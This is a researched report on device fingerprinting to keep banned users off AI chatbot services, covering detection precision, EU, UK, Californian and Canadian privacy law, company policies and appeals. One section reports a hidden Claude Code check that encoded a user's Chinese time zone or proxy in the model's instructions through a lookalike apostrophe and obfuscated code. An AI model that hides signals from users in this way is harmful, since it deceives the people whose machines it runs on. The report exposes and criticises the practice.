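AUC doesn't measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. The test for new accounts had about 57 innocent pairings for every real case of evasion. At that ratio, a classifier with an AUC of 0.85 might catch 60% of evaders while flagging 10% of everyone else, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. The share would be even lower on a service where evaders were rarer.

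Niverthi and colleagues also tried to match returning users to their banned accounts. The correct account was among the top five candidates 99% of the time. But every user in this test was already known to be an evader, and the system chose from only about 50 recently banned accounts, which always included the right one. An AI company would have to search millions of banned accounts without knowing whether any of them belonged to the new user.

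The study also cites a Reddit statistic from 2020 that volunteer moderators identify only 10% of evaders. Reddit can see data that its moderators can't, such as IP addresses. Niverthi and colleagues point out that IP addresses cause errors too, and warn moderators not to penalise anyone purely on suspicion of ban evasion.

Stripe makes much stronger claims. In its talk, it says its fraud tool, Radar, identifies abusive free trials with 95% precision. Stripe sells the tool, and it doesn't explain how it established that the other 5% of flagged trials came from honest customers. It also says its models detect 155,000 fraudulent trials a day. If that number includes everything the models flag, 95% precision would mean wrongly flagging about 7,750 honest people a day.

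The high precision is plausible partly because this kind of abuse is so common. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* reports that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies are linked to people opening several accounts to exploit offers or spread out stolen cards. Stripe's talk gives a figure of 14%, and an interview about Stripe published by Every gives about 7%. The lowest figure is still 70 times the share of returning banned users in the invented example. If 7% to 17% of sign-ups came from people on the blocklist and nothing else changed, the fingerprint's precision in that example would rise from 6% to between 82% and 92%.

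A tool with 95% precision when 14% of sign-ups are abusive would have only about 10% precision when one in 1,000 is abusive, assuming its error rates stay the same. An AI company therefore can't assume that a tool with a good record against free-trial abuse will work as well against people banned for planning violence.

### Free trials and violent threats

Whether a given precision is good enough depends on what the service does about a match. Let F be the harm of acting against an innocent person, M the harm that acting against a real returning user prevents, and P the chance that the match is right. Acting does more good than harm, on average, if PM > (1 − P)F, or

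P > F / (F + M).

M is fairly small for free trials. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 trials at four AI businesses over two months and prevented an estimated $4.4 million in losses, or about $8 per trial. If refusing an honest customer cost a company $32 in lost business, blocking matches would save money only if at least 80% of them were right. A fingerprint match with 6% precision is far below that threshold, but the combination of two signals, at 97%, would be good enough if few people shared devices.

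Small losses from missed matches add up, and they can leave honest newcomers with a worse offer even if no one wrongly accuses them of anything. Vo (2026), in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, writes that abuse of her AI product cost her tens of thousands of dollars in a year and that she eventually ended free trials. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, required a payment card for trials before it also ended them, as its product manager Jacob Witt explains in Stripe's talk.

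F also includes harm that never appears in a company's accounts. Someone who needs the tool for work may lose much more than $32, especially if other services act on the same match. Bakouch says that when Stripe blocks a stolen card at one business, it flags the device's fingerprint and IP address across its whole network. If an AI company relied on a shared list like that, an innocent person whose phone matched an entry could be flagged at several services at once.

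M can be enormous for violent threats, but precision will usually be very low because so few people who sign up are dangerous. Suppose the service keeps a separate blocklist of 1,000 devices whose owners it banned for planning violence, and five of those owners return among the million sign-ups. If the service recognises three of them and makes up to 1,000 false matches, precision could be as low as 0.3%.

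If the service refused every match, it would lock out more than 300 innocent people for each dangerous one. If it sent the matches for review instead, one person working at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour could check them in about two weeks, though reading conversations might take longer than checking network alerts. An extra review does much less harm than a refusal, so F is smaller and the service can justify acting on weaker evidence. Requiring the second signal would cut the reviewer's work to two or three accounts, but it would miss half of the dangerous people the fingerprint had recognised. A company might reasonably require that signal before refusing a free trial but not before reviewing an account for violence.

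M is the harm that the service prevents, which may be much less than the harm a banned user could do, because someone refused on one laptop may get in on a borrowed phone an hour later. If the service misses a match, it can still ban the new account for what its owner does with it. In the Wikipedia data, 68% of the second accounts were active for less time than the first. A few more days of spam do limited damage, but someone planning an attack may need the account for only an afternoon.

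## Is consent needed to fingerprint a device for enforcement?

In the European Union, a company probably needs consent to fingerprint a device to enforce a ban. California requires notice rather than consent, while the UK and Canada have exceptions that could cover some bans.

EU law treats fingerprinting as two acts. A company first reads information from a device, which the ePrivacy Directive regulates. It then uses that information to decide whether to let someone use the service, which falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the information is personal data. A company can have a good reason under the GDPR to use a fingerprint and still have broken the ePrivacy rules by collecting it.

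### Reading information from a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie rule, covers "the storing of information, or the gaining of access to information already stored" on a user's device. A company may do either only if the user consents after receiving clear information about the purpose. The rule makes exceptions for transmitting a communication over a network and for access that is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

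In *Opinion 9/2014 on the application of Directive 2002/58/EC to device fingerprinting* (2014), the EU privacy regulators of the Article 29 Working Party concluded that companies can't avoid asking for consent by fingerprinting devices instead of using cookies, as some had hoped to do. The regulators reasoned that it doesn't matter who put the information on the device. A company needs consent to read a MAC address set by the manufacturer, just as it does to read a contact list that the phone's owner typed in.

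The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, takes the view in its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) that a company gains access whenever it actively takes steps to obtain information from a device, usually by sending it instructions. JavaScript on a web page counts, as does installed software that reports back over the network. The rule would therefore cover a canvas test on a sign-up page and a coding assistant that reads the number of a laptop's network card. It applies whether or not the information is personal data, and it protects companies' devices as well as private ones.

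The need for consent is less clear for passive fingerprinting, which uses only what the browser sends anyway, such as the user agent. The EDPB says the rule "may still apply" when a device sends information because of how a protocol works. A service that used only this information might argue that it had accessed nothing on the device, but its fingerprints would be much weaker. It couldn't make the same argument after adding a canvas test, because the Working Party requires consent for a fingerprint even if only some of its elements come from accessing the device.

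These guidelines aren't binding, but Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law* notes that they significantly influence regulators and courts. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) calls the EDPB's interpretation very wide and says the final version of October 2024 differed little from the draft. Rigo Wenning (2024), of the web standards body W3C, pointed out that this interpretation would cover even counting the fonts on a device, and that courts might not accept it.

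### Is keeping banned users out "strictly necessary"?

The EDPB deliberately left the exceptions to the consent requirement out of its guidelines, so the main guidance on them is still the 2014 opinion and a 2012 opinion on cookies. The 2014 opinion examines several uses of fingerprinting.

| Use of the fingerprint | Consent needed? |
|---|---|
| Counting a website's visitors | Yes |
| Targeting advertisements | Yes |
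| Restricting an account to certain devices | Yes |
| Detecting repeated failed logins | No |
| Fitting a page to the screen | No |

The Article 29 Working Party considers a music subscription that works on only a limited number of devices, and concludes that fingerprinting is not strictly necessary to enforce the limit. OpenAI has reportedly placed a similar limit on paid accounts. A ban is not the same as a device limit, but it also controls who can use a service, so the example suggests that fingerprinting to enforce a ban needs consent too.

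The Working Party exempts fingerprinting from consent when it makes a requested service more secure for its user, for example by detecting failed logins, but not when it protects "websites or third party services that have not been explicitly requested". This wording is ambiguous. If "explicitly requested" describes only the third-party services, the exception never covers fingerprinting that a website uses to protect itself. If it describes the websites too, the exception might cover fingerprinting that protects a chatbot someone has asked to use.

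A company could argue for the broader interpretation by saying that people who sign up for a chatbot want it to work well, and it won't if returning spammers use up its capacity or take over other people's accounts. The 2012 opinion gives this argument some support, because its exempt examples include mechanisms that protect a login system from abuse, which protect the company as well as the customer.

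On the narrower interpretation, the relevant service is the one this particular user requested. A chatbot can answer a question without knowing how the user's laptop draws a canvas image. The company runs that test for its own benefit or for other people's safety, so that it can refuse service to banned users. It is therefore hard to see how the test can be strictly necessary to provide the service the user requested.

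The narrower interpretation seems more convincing for most bans. The broader one is strongest when the misuse harms the service itself, as with automated attacks on logins. It is weaker for someone banned for planning violence, because the ban mostly protects people who are not customers, and the chatbot would work normally without it. Preventing violence is a far better reason to act than preventing spam, but Article 5(3) has no general exception for good reasons.

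Even the broader interpretation requires fingerprinting to be strictly necessary. The service doesn't know whom it will ban, so it has to fingerprint everyone in advance, and it would have to justify reading the devices of millions of people who will never break its rules. This would be difficult if most matches were wrong, as in the earlier invented example with 6% precision, or if a banned person could get back in with a second phone.

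A company also can't avoid the consent requirement by reusing fingerprints it already collects to protect customers' accounts, because the Working Party's security exception applies only if the company uses the data just for that purpose.

In March 2023 the French regulator, CNIL, fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000, partly for using Google's reCAPTCHA without consent. reCAPTCHA reads information from a visitor's device to tell people from bots. Cityscoot argued that it used the tool only to secure logins, but CNIL rejected this because Google could also use the data for its own analysis. An AI company could face the same objection if its fraud-detection supplier pooled device data from different customers.

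### Using the fingerprint: legitimate interests

A fingerprint linked to an account is normally personal data, so the company also needs a legal basis under the GDPR to use it. Hashing the fingerprint doesn't change this if the company can still use the hash to single someone out. A company that relies on approximate matching can't hash the whole fingerprint anyway.

The most likely ground is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). A company can rely on it if it has a legitimate purpose, the processing is necessary for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

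The purpose is the easiest part to justify. Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, preventing fraud and protecting networks are legitimate interests, and preventing violence would surely qualify too. But "enforcing our terms" is too broad to assess, because it could cover anything from preventing a mass shooting to preventing someone from claiming two free trials.

The company must then show that it couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose by less intrusive means. It might first try comparing payment cards, which it already has for paying customers. It should also collect no more data than it needs, although collecting less about each user can increase false matches, which would put more people under suspicion wrongly.

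How the interests balance depends on what the person was banned for, what they could expect and what happens after a match. A company has a strong case if it keeps the fingerprints of 1,000 people banned for threats and uses them only to send matching new accounts to a reviewer. Its case is weaker if it keeps the fingerprints of 300,000 spammers and refuses every account that matches. The balance also includes the interests of honest customers, because the company fingerprints all of them and most have no reason to expect it. The GDPR has separate rules for refusals made by software alone.

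Passing this test doesn't replace consent under the ePrivacy Directive. The Working Party treats consent to read a device and consent to use personal data as separate requirements, although a company can ask for both at once if users clearly understand what they are agreeing to. The EDPB goes further in its guidelines on connected cars, saying that if a company needs consent to read a device, consent is usually also the right ground for using the data.

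### Objections and deletion

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object, for reasons relating to their particular situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. While it decides, Article 18 generally requires it to stop using the data, with exceptions such as protecting another person's rights.

A woman who shares a laptop with her banned brother would have strong grounds to object if a match affected her account. Her brother's objection would probably fail if his ban was recent and serious. But neither is likely to object unless they know the company keeps the laptop's fingerprint.

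The right to object doesn't apply to processing that is necessary to perform a contract. A company might therefore prefer to justify fingerprinting as necessary to enforce its terms of service, which are a contract. But the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on online contracts say that monitoring customers to prevent fraud likely goes beyond what is necessary to perform a contract. The argument is even weaker after a ban, when the company no longer provides the service.

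The GDPR doesn't set a time limit for keeping a banned person's fingerprint. Article 5 allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, and Article 13 requires the company to tell people the period or how it decides on one. Half of the banned users in the Wikipedia study were back within about five days. If spammers on an AI service return as quickly, keeping their fingerprints for a year would be hard to justify. A longer period is easier to defend for someone who planned an attack, because failing to detect their return even once could be disastrous.

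A lifetime ban doesn't justify keeping the fingerprint for life, because after several years the device may well belong to someone else, and the company can still refuse the banned person if it recognises them in some other way.

### Why asking for consent doesn't work well

If a service asked every new user for permission to fingerprint their device, banned users would have a reason to refuse. If the service admitted people who refused, its blocklist would catch only the banned users who agreed without thinking about it.

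The service could refuse an account to anyone who declines fingerprinting, but honest newcomers would then have to accept it to sign up, and the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Under Recital 42, consent isn't freely given if the person has no genuine choice or can't refuse without detriment. Someone who needs a particular AI tool for work has little choice, especially if its competitors ask for the same permission.

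People can also withdraw their consent at any time. A user could agree at sign-up, misuse the service, and then withdraw consent after the ban. The company would then have to delete the fingerprint it needs to enforce the ban, unless it had another legal ground for keeping it.

A better option is to give newcomers a real choice between letting the service read their device and proving in some other way that they weren't banned. For ordinary logins, the Article 29 Working Party suggests one-time passwords or e-mail confirmation instead of a fingerprint. Neither would help much with bans, because a banned person can easily open a new e-mail account. The alternative would have to be something harder to replace, such as a payment card or a phone number.

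If newcomers refused to share their browser data as often as the people in Berke and colleagues' survey did, about a third would need a card check instead of fingerprinting. Some of them would have no card or would consider the card check more intrusive than the fingerprint.

### The proposed EU exception for security

The EU may soon add a security exception to its consent rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws that would let companies read devices without consent for a short list of purposes. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, includes "maintaining or restoring the security of a service provided by the controller", as long as the user requested the service.

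EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, called for "narrow and verifiable limits" on any exception that allows access to a device without consent, to avoid new forms of tracking. Verifiable limits matter when companies use fingerprinting to enforce bans, because outsiders can see a script reading a device but not what the company later does with the result.

Member states' governments agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, reports that their version keeps the rule in the ePrivacy Directive and exempts six purposes, including technical security. The governments tightened the Commission's requirement that access be "necessary" for a listed purpose to "solely related to and strictly necessary for", which would exclude a fingerprint that a company also used for marketing. A company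 that qualified would no longer need a separate GDPR ground to use the personal data later for the same purpose.

The proposed security exception would help an AI company keep out people who attack its systems. It is less clear that the exception would cover someone banned for violent prompts, who threatens other people rather than the chatbot's security. The proposal may also suggest that current law has no such exception, although lawmakers sometimes write down a rule just to settle an argument.

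None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can start, and members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Cornelißen (2026, *Daten-Omnibus*) expects Parliament to decide in February 2027, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org. EU leaders had wanted an agreement by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, progress report).

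### The UK's exception for fraud

The UK kept the EU's cookie rule after Brexit, as regulation 6 of its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added exceptions, in force since February 2026. The Act also gives examples of access that counts as strictly necessary for a requested service, including access needed to prevent or detect fraud in connection with that service.

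This gives British companies a better argument than EU companies have for fingerprinting devices to stop people who pay with stolen cards or open hundreds of free trials. It doesn't obviously cover every banned user. Someone who is banned for violent content, returns under a false name and pays the full price has deceived the company but hasn't clearly committed fraud. The list contains only examples, so the company could still argue that recognising this person is strictly necessary, but it would face the same objections as in the EU.

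The Act gives companies more freedom to use personal data once they have it. It creates "recognised legitimate interests", which include preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. A company relying on one of these must still show that it needs to use the data, but no longer has to weigh its interest against the person's. Using a fingerprint to help stop a planned attack could qualify, but using one against someone who only broke a rule on adult content probably couldn't.

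The reform on reading devices gives fraud as an example but not violence, while the reform on using data adds a ground that covers crime in general. An AI company may therefore find it easier to justify using a dangerous person's device fingerprint than collecting it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, covers fingerprinting in its guidance on technologies that store or access information on devices. In December 2024 it criticised Google for relaxing its rules on fingerprinting by advertisers, and said fingerprinting is not a fair way to track people online because it reduces their choice and control. Enforcing a ban is a better reason to fingerprint devices than advertising, but it gives users no more control over the fingerprint. The Act also raised the maximum fine for breaking these rules from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover,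 whichever is higher.

### California's rules on notice

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) generally lets businesses collect personal information without asking first. They must tell people what they collect, why, and either how long they intend to keep it or how they will decide how long to keep it. They may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose.

Device fingerprints fall within the California Consumer Privacy Act. Section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code defines a unique identifier as a persistent identifier that can recognise a person or device over time and across services. This includes "probabilistic" identifiers, which identify someone with a certainty of "more probable than not". On a literal reading, a fingerprint whose matches are correct only 6% of the time wouldn't meet that standard, but it would usually still be personal information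 because the company links it to an account.

The CCPA also recognises security as a business purpose, and defines it more broadly than the proposed EU exception does. The definition includes resisting "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions" and protecting people's physical safety. An AI company could reasonably apply it to both a spammer and someone planning an attack. The company could refuse a banned person's request to delete their fingerprint as long as keeping it was reasonably necessary and proportionate for security.

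Californians can tell a business not to sell their data or share it for targeted advertising across websites. Opting out doesn't stop the business from using a fingerprint for its own security, or from sending it to a supplier that works only on its behalf.

### Canada's exception for investigations

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, requires consent by default. Under section 6.1, consent is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand what they are agreeing to and its consequences. A business also can't require people, as a condition of service, to accept more data collection than it needs for a legitimate and clearly stated purpose. Section 5(3) also requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances.

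The exception in section 7(1)(b) seems to fit covert enforcement. It allows a business to collect information without a person's knowledge or consent if asking would compromise the information's availability or accuracy, and if the collection is reasonable for investigating a breach of an agreement or of Canadian law. Terms of service are an agreement, and a banned user who knew about the check might switch devices.

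The exception suits an investigation of a particular account better than routine fingerprinting. A company that suspected a new account belonged to someone it had banned could argue that it needed to read the device without warning. It would be harder to argue that it was investigating a breach by every new user, since most have done nothing wrong. To fingerprint everyone at sign-up, the company would probably need to explain the practice and get consent.

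Quebec has its own, stricter law. A business that uses technology able to identify, locate or profile people must first tell them about it and explain how to activate those functions. This suggests the functions should be off by default, which would defeat the purpose of checking for banned users.

### What the companies' policies disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that they collect device data and may use it to combat misuse, but neither clearly describes a blocklist of devices.

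OpenAI's 2025 privacy policy for Europe lists a device's name, operating system, browser and identifiers among the data the company collects. One stated purpose is to prevent misuse of its services. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for this when it has no specific legal obligation.

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2023), an archived version, is more specific about the legal ground, with a table that bases enforcement of the company's terms on both contract and legitimate interests. For this enforcement, the company uses "Technical Information", which includes browser plug-ins, the time zone and "probabilistic identifiers". A later, undated version also lists these identifiers and gives "detecting, preventing and enforcing violations of our terms" as a legitimate interest.

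"Probabilistic identifiers" is a term from Californian law that could well describe a device fingerprint. Its use doesn't prove that Anthropic fingerprints devices, because companies often write their policies to cover anything they might collect. The later policy describes device information as something the device or browser "automatically sends". This fits a user agent but not a canvas test, which the browser performs only when a script triggers it. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it uses cookies, scripts and similar technologies to "recognize you".

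A customer who read either of Anthropic's policies could work out that the company might use technical data against people who break its rules, but not whether it compares the customer's laptop with those of banned users or what happens if it finds a match. Anthropic says it keeps personal data for "as long as reasonably necessary", which doesn't specify a length of time.

These policies don't apply when Anthropic processes data on behalf of a business customer. If a student uses a homework app built on Claude, the app maker's policy applies instead, and the app maker is generally responsible for finding a legal ground to fingerprint the student's phone.

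### The hidden check in Claude Code

In 2026 a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 found an undisclosed check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. The check had been in the software since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and the release notes didn't mention it.

If a user connected through a proxy (a server that relays their traffic), Claude Code checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi. It also searched the proxy's address for Chinese domains and the names of Chinese AI labs. It hid the results in the background instructions it sends to the model, by changing the date format and replacing the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with a near-identical character. Users couldn't see the difference, but Anthropic could read it. The code was also lightly scrambled, so a simple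 text search wouldn't find it.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called the check "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. He added that the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check, and would do so in the next day's release.

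The check flagged a kind of environment, so it wasn't a device fingerprint in the usual sense. Two strangers in Shanghai using the same proxy would have produced the same marker, and Anthropic couldn't have used that marker to tell which of them it had banned. The Decoder's account doesn't show that Anthropic used the check to link accounts to banned devices. The check may still have helped detect resellers, whose customers are often people Anthropic doesn't serve, but it could also have flagged an employee in Shanghai using an ordinary company proxy.

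The legal questions are similar, however. As the EDPB interprets the law, software gains access to information on someone's computer when it reads the time zone and proxy setting and sends back the result. Anthropic would therefore have needed consent or an exception in the EU. Its undated privacy policy mentioned time zones, connection information and enforcement of its terms, so it could argue that it had disclosed the collection in general terms. But a user who read the policy would have been unlikely to expect the company to hide the result in an apostrophe.

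Reddit user LegitMichel777 called the covert transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust" and pointed out that Claude Code can read files and run commands on a user's machine. People who give a program that much access have to rely on its maker to disclose what it does. LegitMichel777 also argued that skilled attackers could easily bypass the check. Anyone who knew about it could indeed have changed their computer's time zone.

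### How much can a company keep secret?

A company has a reason to hide some details of its fingerprinting. If it published the attributes it compares and the score that counts as a match, a banned user could change just enough attributes to get back in. Even a general announcement that it fingerprints devices would prompt some banned users to use another device. These would mostly be casual returners, the people fingerprinting is best at catching.

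Most of the information the law requires companies to disclose would do little to help someone disguise a device. Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a company must explain why it uses personal data, its legal ground for doing so, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. It doesn't have to publish its matching rules. A company could tell new users that it reads technical details of their device, compares them with those of devices used by banned accounts, and deletes a banned device's details after a certain period. A banned user would learn that the company compares devices, but not which changes would defeat the comparison.

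Such a notice would also help people who are wrongly matched. A student who is refused an account on a university computer could guess that someone else had misused the computer, and could tell the company. Without the notice, the student might assume that the website was broken, or keep trying from the same machine and look more suspicious.

A company can keep its fingerprint scoring secret by running it on its own servers, but anyone can inspect a script that runs in their browser, and a determined user can take apart an installed program. A hidden check on a user's device can therefore catch people only until someone finds it and tells others.

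## What happens to a person who is wrongly matched?

A person wrongly matched with a banned user has no conduct of their own to explain, unlike someone wrongly banned for a prompt, who can say what they meant by it. Someone else broke the rules, perhaps on a laptop the matched person has never touched. The matched person may not know that the company compares devices, and they can't inspect the blocklist to see what they matched.

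The appeal procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly suit people who already have accounts. OpenAI asks for "relevant information about your account activity" and an explanation of why the closure was a mistake. People must log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form, according to the company's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. A new user blocked at sign-up has no account activity to describe and may have no account to log in with.

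Neither company lists a link to a banned user among its reasons for closing accounts, though both cite breaches of their terms, which could include ban evasion. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify you with details and reasons". A wrongly matched student who isn't told the reason might use her one appeal to defend a harmless question about chemistry.

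### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

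It is unclear whether losing access to a chatbot is significant enough to fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The GDPR gives the example of a refused online credit application, whereas someone turned away by one chatbot can often use another. A freelancer who loses years of work in a closed account has a stronger case than a newcomer who wanted to try a free version.

The article allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

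Article 22 may still apply when a company buys its matches from a supplier. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a German credit agency that calculated people's credit scores and passed them to lenders. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog explains that the court relied on a finding that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

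By the same reasoning, if an AI company refused nearly everyone whom a fraud-detection firm flagged, the firm itself might be making automated decisions. Adding a reviewer who approves every match without looking at the evidence probably wouldn't change that. A step-up check is easier to defend because most people can pass it, but it amounts to a refusal for someone who can't provide the proof.

### What the company has to explain

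A second ruling, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), deals with what a person can find out about an automated decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a customer couldn't get a mobile phone contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet came out negative, and she asked how the check worked. The court decided that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

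"We use automated tools to prevent abuse" would not meet this standard, because the student can't learn from it which of her data the company used. "We compared technical details of your laptop with those of devices used by banned accounts" comes much closer.

A student wrongly matched to a banned user has a general right under Article 15 of the GDPR to a copy of her personal data, even if a human made the final decision. This should include her laptop's fingerprint and any record linking her account to the banned one. The company can leave out details about the banned person, because Article 15 also protects other people's rights.

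Article 16 of the GDPR lets a wrongly matched student correct inaccurate data, but each fact behind the match may be accurate. Her laptop does have the recorded screen and graphics card, and a banned person may have used it. The company's mistake is to infer that both accounts belong to the same person, so she should ask it to correct or delete that link rather than the fingerprint. The company normally has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests, which is too slow if she needs the account for coursework due within days.

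### Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) could give her a more direct remedy. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must give reasons when it suspends or closes an account for breaking its rules, and must say whether it used automation. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and bars them from deciding those complaints by software alone. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body.

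It is unsettled how far these duties apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can answer prompts by searching the web, among other ways (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people's chats don't necessarily involve a search, and that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

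The designation doesn't settle whether OpenAI must give banned users reasons or handle their complaints. Those duties apply to hosting services and online platforms, and a search engine isn't automatically either. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce broad risks, including risks to fundamental rights. That might lead it to study wrongful bans in general, but it doesn't entitle any particular person to an answer.

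OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much of their services the EU Digital Services Act covers. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI includes ChatGPT as well as its search function, and accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

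These duties might not apply to a false match even if the Act fully covered chatbots. Articles 17 and 20 apply when a company acts because of information the user provided, such as an illegal post, but a device match is about who the user seems to be. The student could argue that the company was punishing her for the banned person's prompts. The company could reply that she hadn't provided anything it objected to.

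Social media users, whom the Act clearly covers, still struggle to challenge suspensions. RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within its remit. The body complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms often don't send it the disputed content, so it has to decide many cases for the user by default, and such decisions aren't binding. A device match would be even harder to review, because all the evidence is in the company's records and the user can't supply a screenshot of it.

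### Wrongful suspensions at OpenAI

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It restored the accounts and e-mailed the users within about three hours, according to the timeline in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI didn't explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected in its status updates.

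OpenAI could fix this quickly because one fault had affected many people at once. A single false match doesn't lead to many complaints, so the company may never notice it unless the person appeals.

Losing an appeal can also close off later remedies. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, forum user Madbaron (2026) complained of appealing at once, losing, and then staying banned while OpenAI restored other people's accounts. Support told Madbaron that it couldn't override a final decision, even one made before "a broader fix was in place". An OpenAI employee later replied that this ban came a day before the mass error and that specialists had reviewed it manually, so it may have been correct. Treating decisions as final would still be harsh on a wrongly matched person, who might learn only weeks later that their laptop's previous owner had been banned.

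OpenAI has also reversed at least one ban for "Cyber Abuse". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that the company banned a security researcher for reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). Eleven days later it apologised, restored the account and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. A recruiter reports in the forum thread *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* that they got the same label after pasting in the CVs of candidates for security-testing jobs. Their appeal failed, and the standard wording of the refusal made them doubt that a human had read the appeal. OpenAI wrote in its EU Digital Services Act report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account closures.

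Both cases turned on what people had done with ChatGPT, and both people could at least describe their work.

### The deactivations of November 2026

A new wave of complaints about closed OpenAI accounts began on 7 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes them as unverified. Most of the people it mentions said they received no e-mail and learned of the closure when they tried to log in. One had used a Pro account for five years, and a developer had lost years of saved chats.

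Some of these complaints sound like false matches. *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), reports that many users said they had followed the rules but that OpenAI's system had linked them to accounts it had already banned. It also reports that shared payment cards and devices were common among the closed accounts. The article doesn't explain how the users knew they had been linked, and some of them may have left out things they had done.

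机器之心 lists other possible causes, including a crackdown on resellers, new usage rules due on 20 November and the limits on paid accounts per device reported a few days earlier, but treats them all as speculation. 金融界's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) reports that one Pro user, who protected their account with a physical security key, guessed that the cause was connecting through VPN servers in different regions.

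OpenAI Support did not explain the closures. It replied that it couldn't handle appeals on a public forum, and directed people to the link in their ban e-mail, an appeal form or the help centre. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reports that, as of 8 November, OpenAI had not announced the closures or published a total. There is no evidence that a fingerprint collision caused any of the November closures, the June suspensions or the "Cyber Abuse" bans.

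### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes totals for appeals. The figures for 2024 and 2026 come from its reports, and those for late 2025 come from *Public Data. Public Sources*, a No AI Lockout campaign page that reproduces Anthropic's figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
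| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or corrected a single large error. The totals don't show which of these explains the rise, or how many of the bans involved a link to another account.

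In each period, only 3% to 4% of banned accounts led to an appeal. Many of the rest probably belonged to spammers who knew why they were banned, but some innocent people must have given up or opened another account. If wrongly matched people also appealed only 3.5% of the time, a service that made 9,940 false matches would hear from about 350 of them. It would not know about the other 9,600 or so, even if it decided every appeal correctly.

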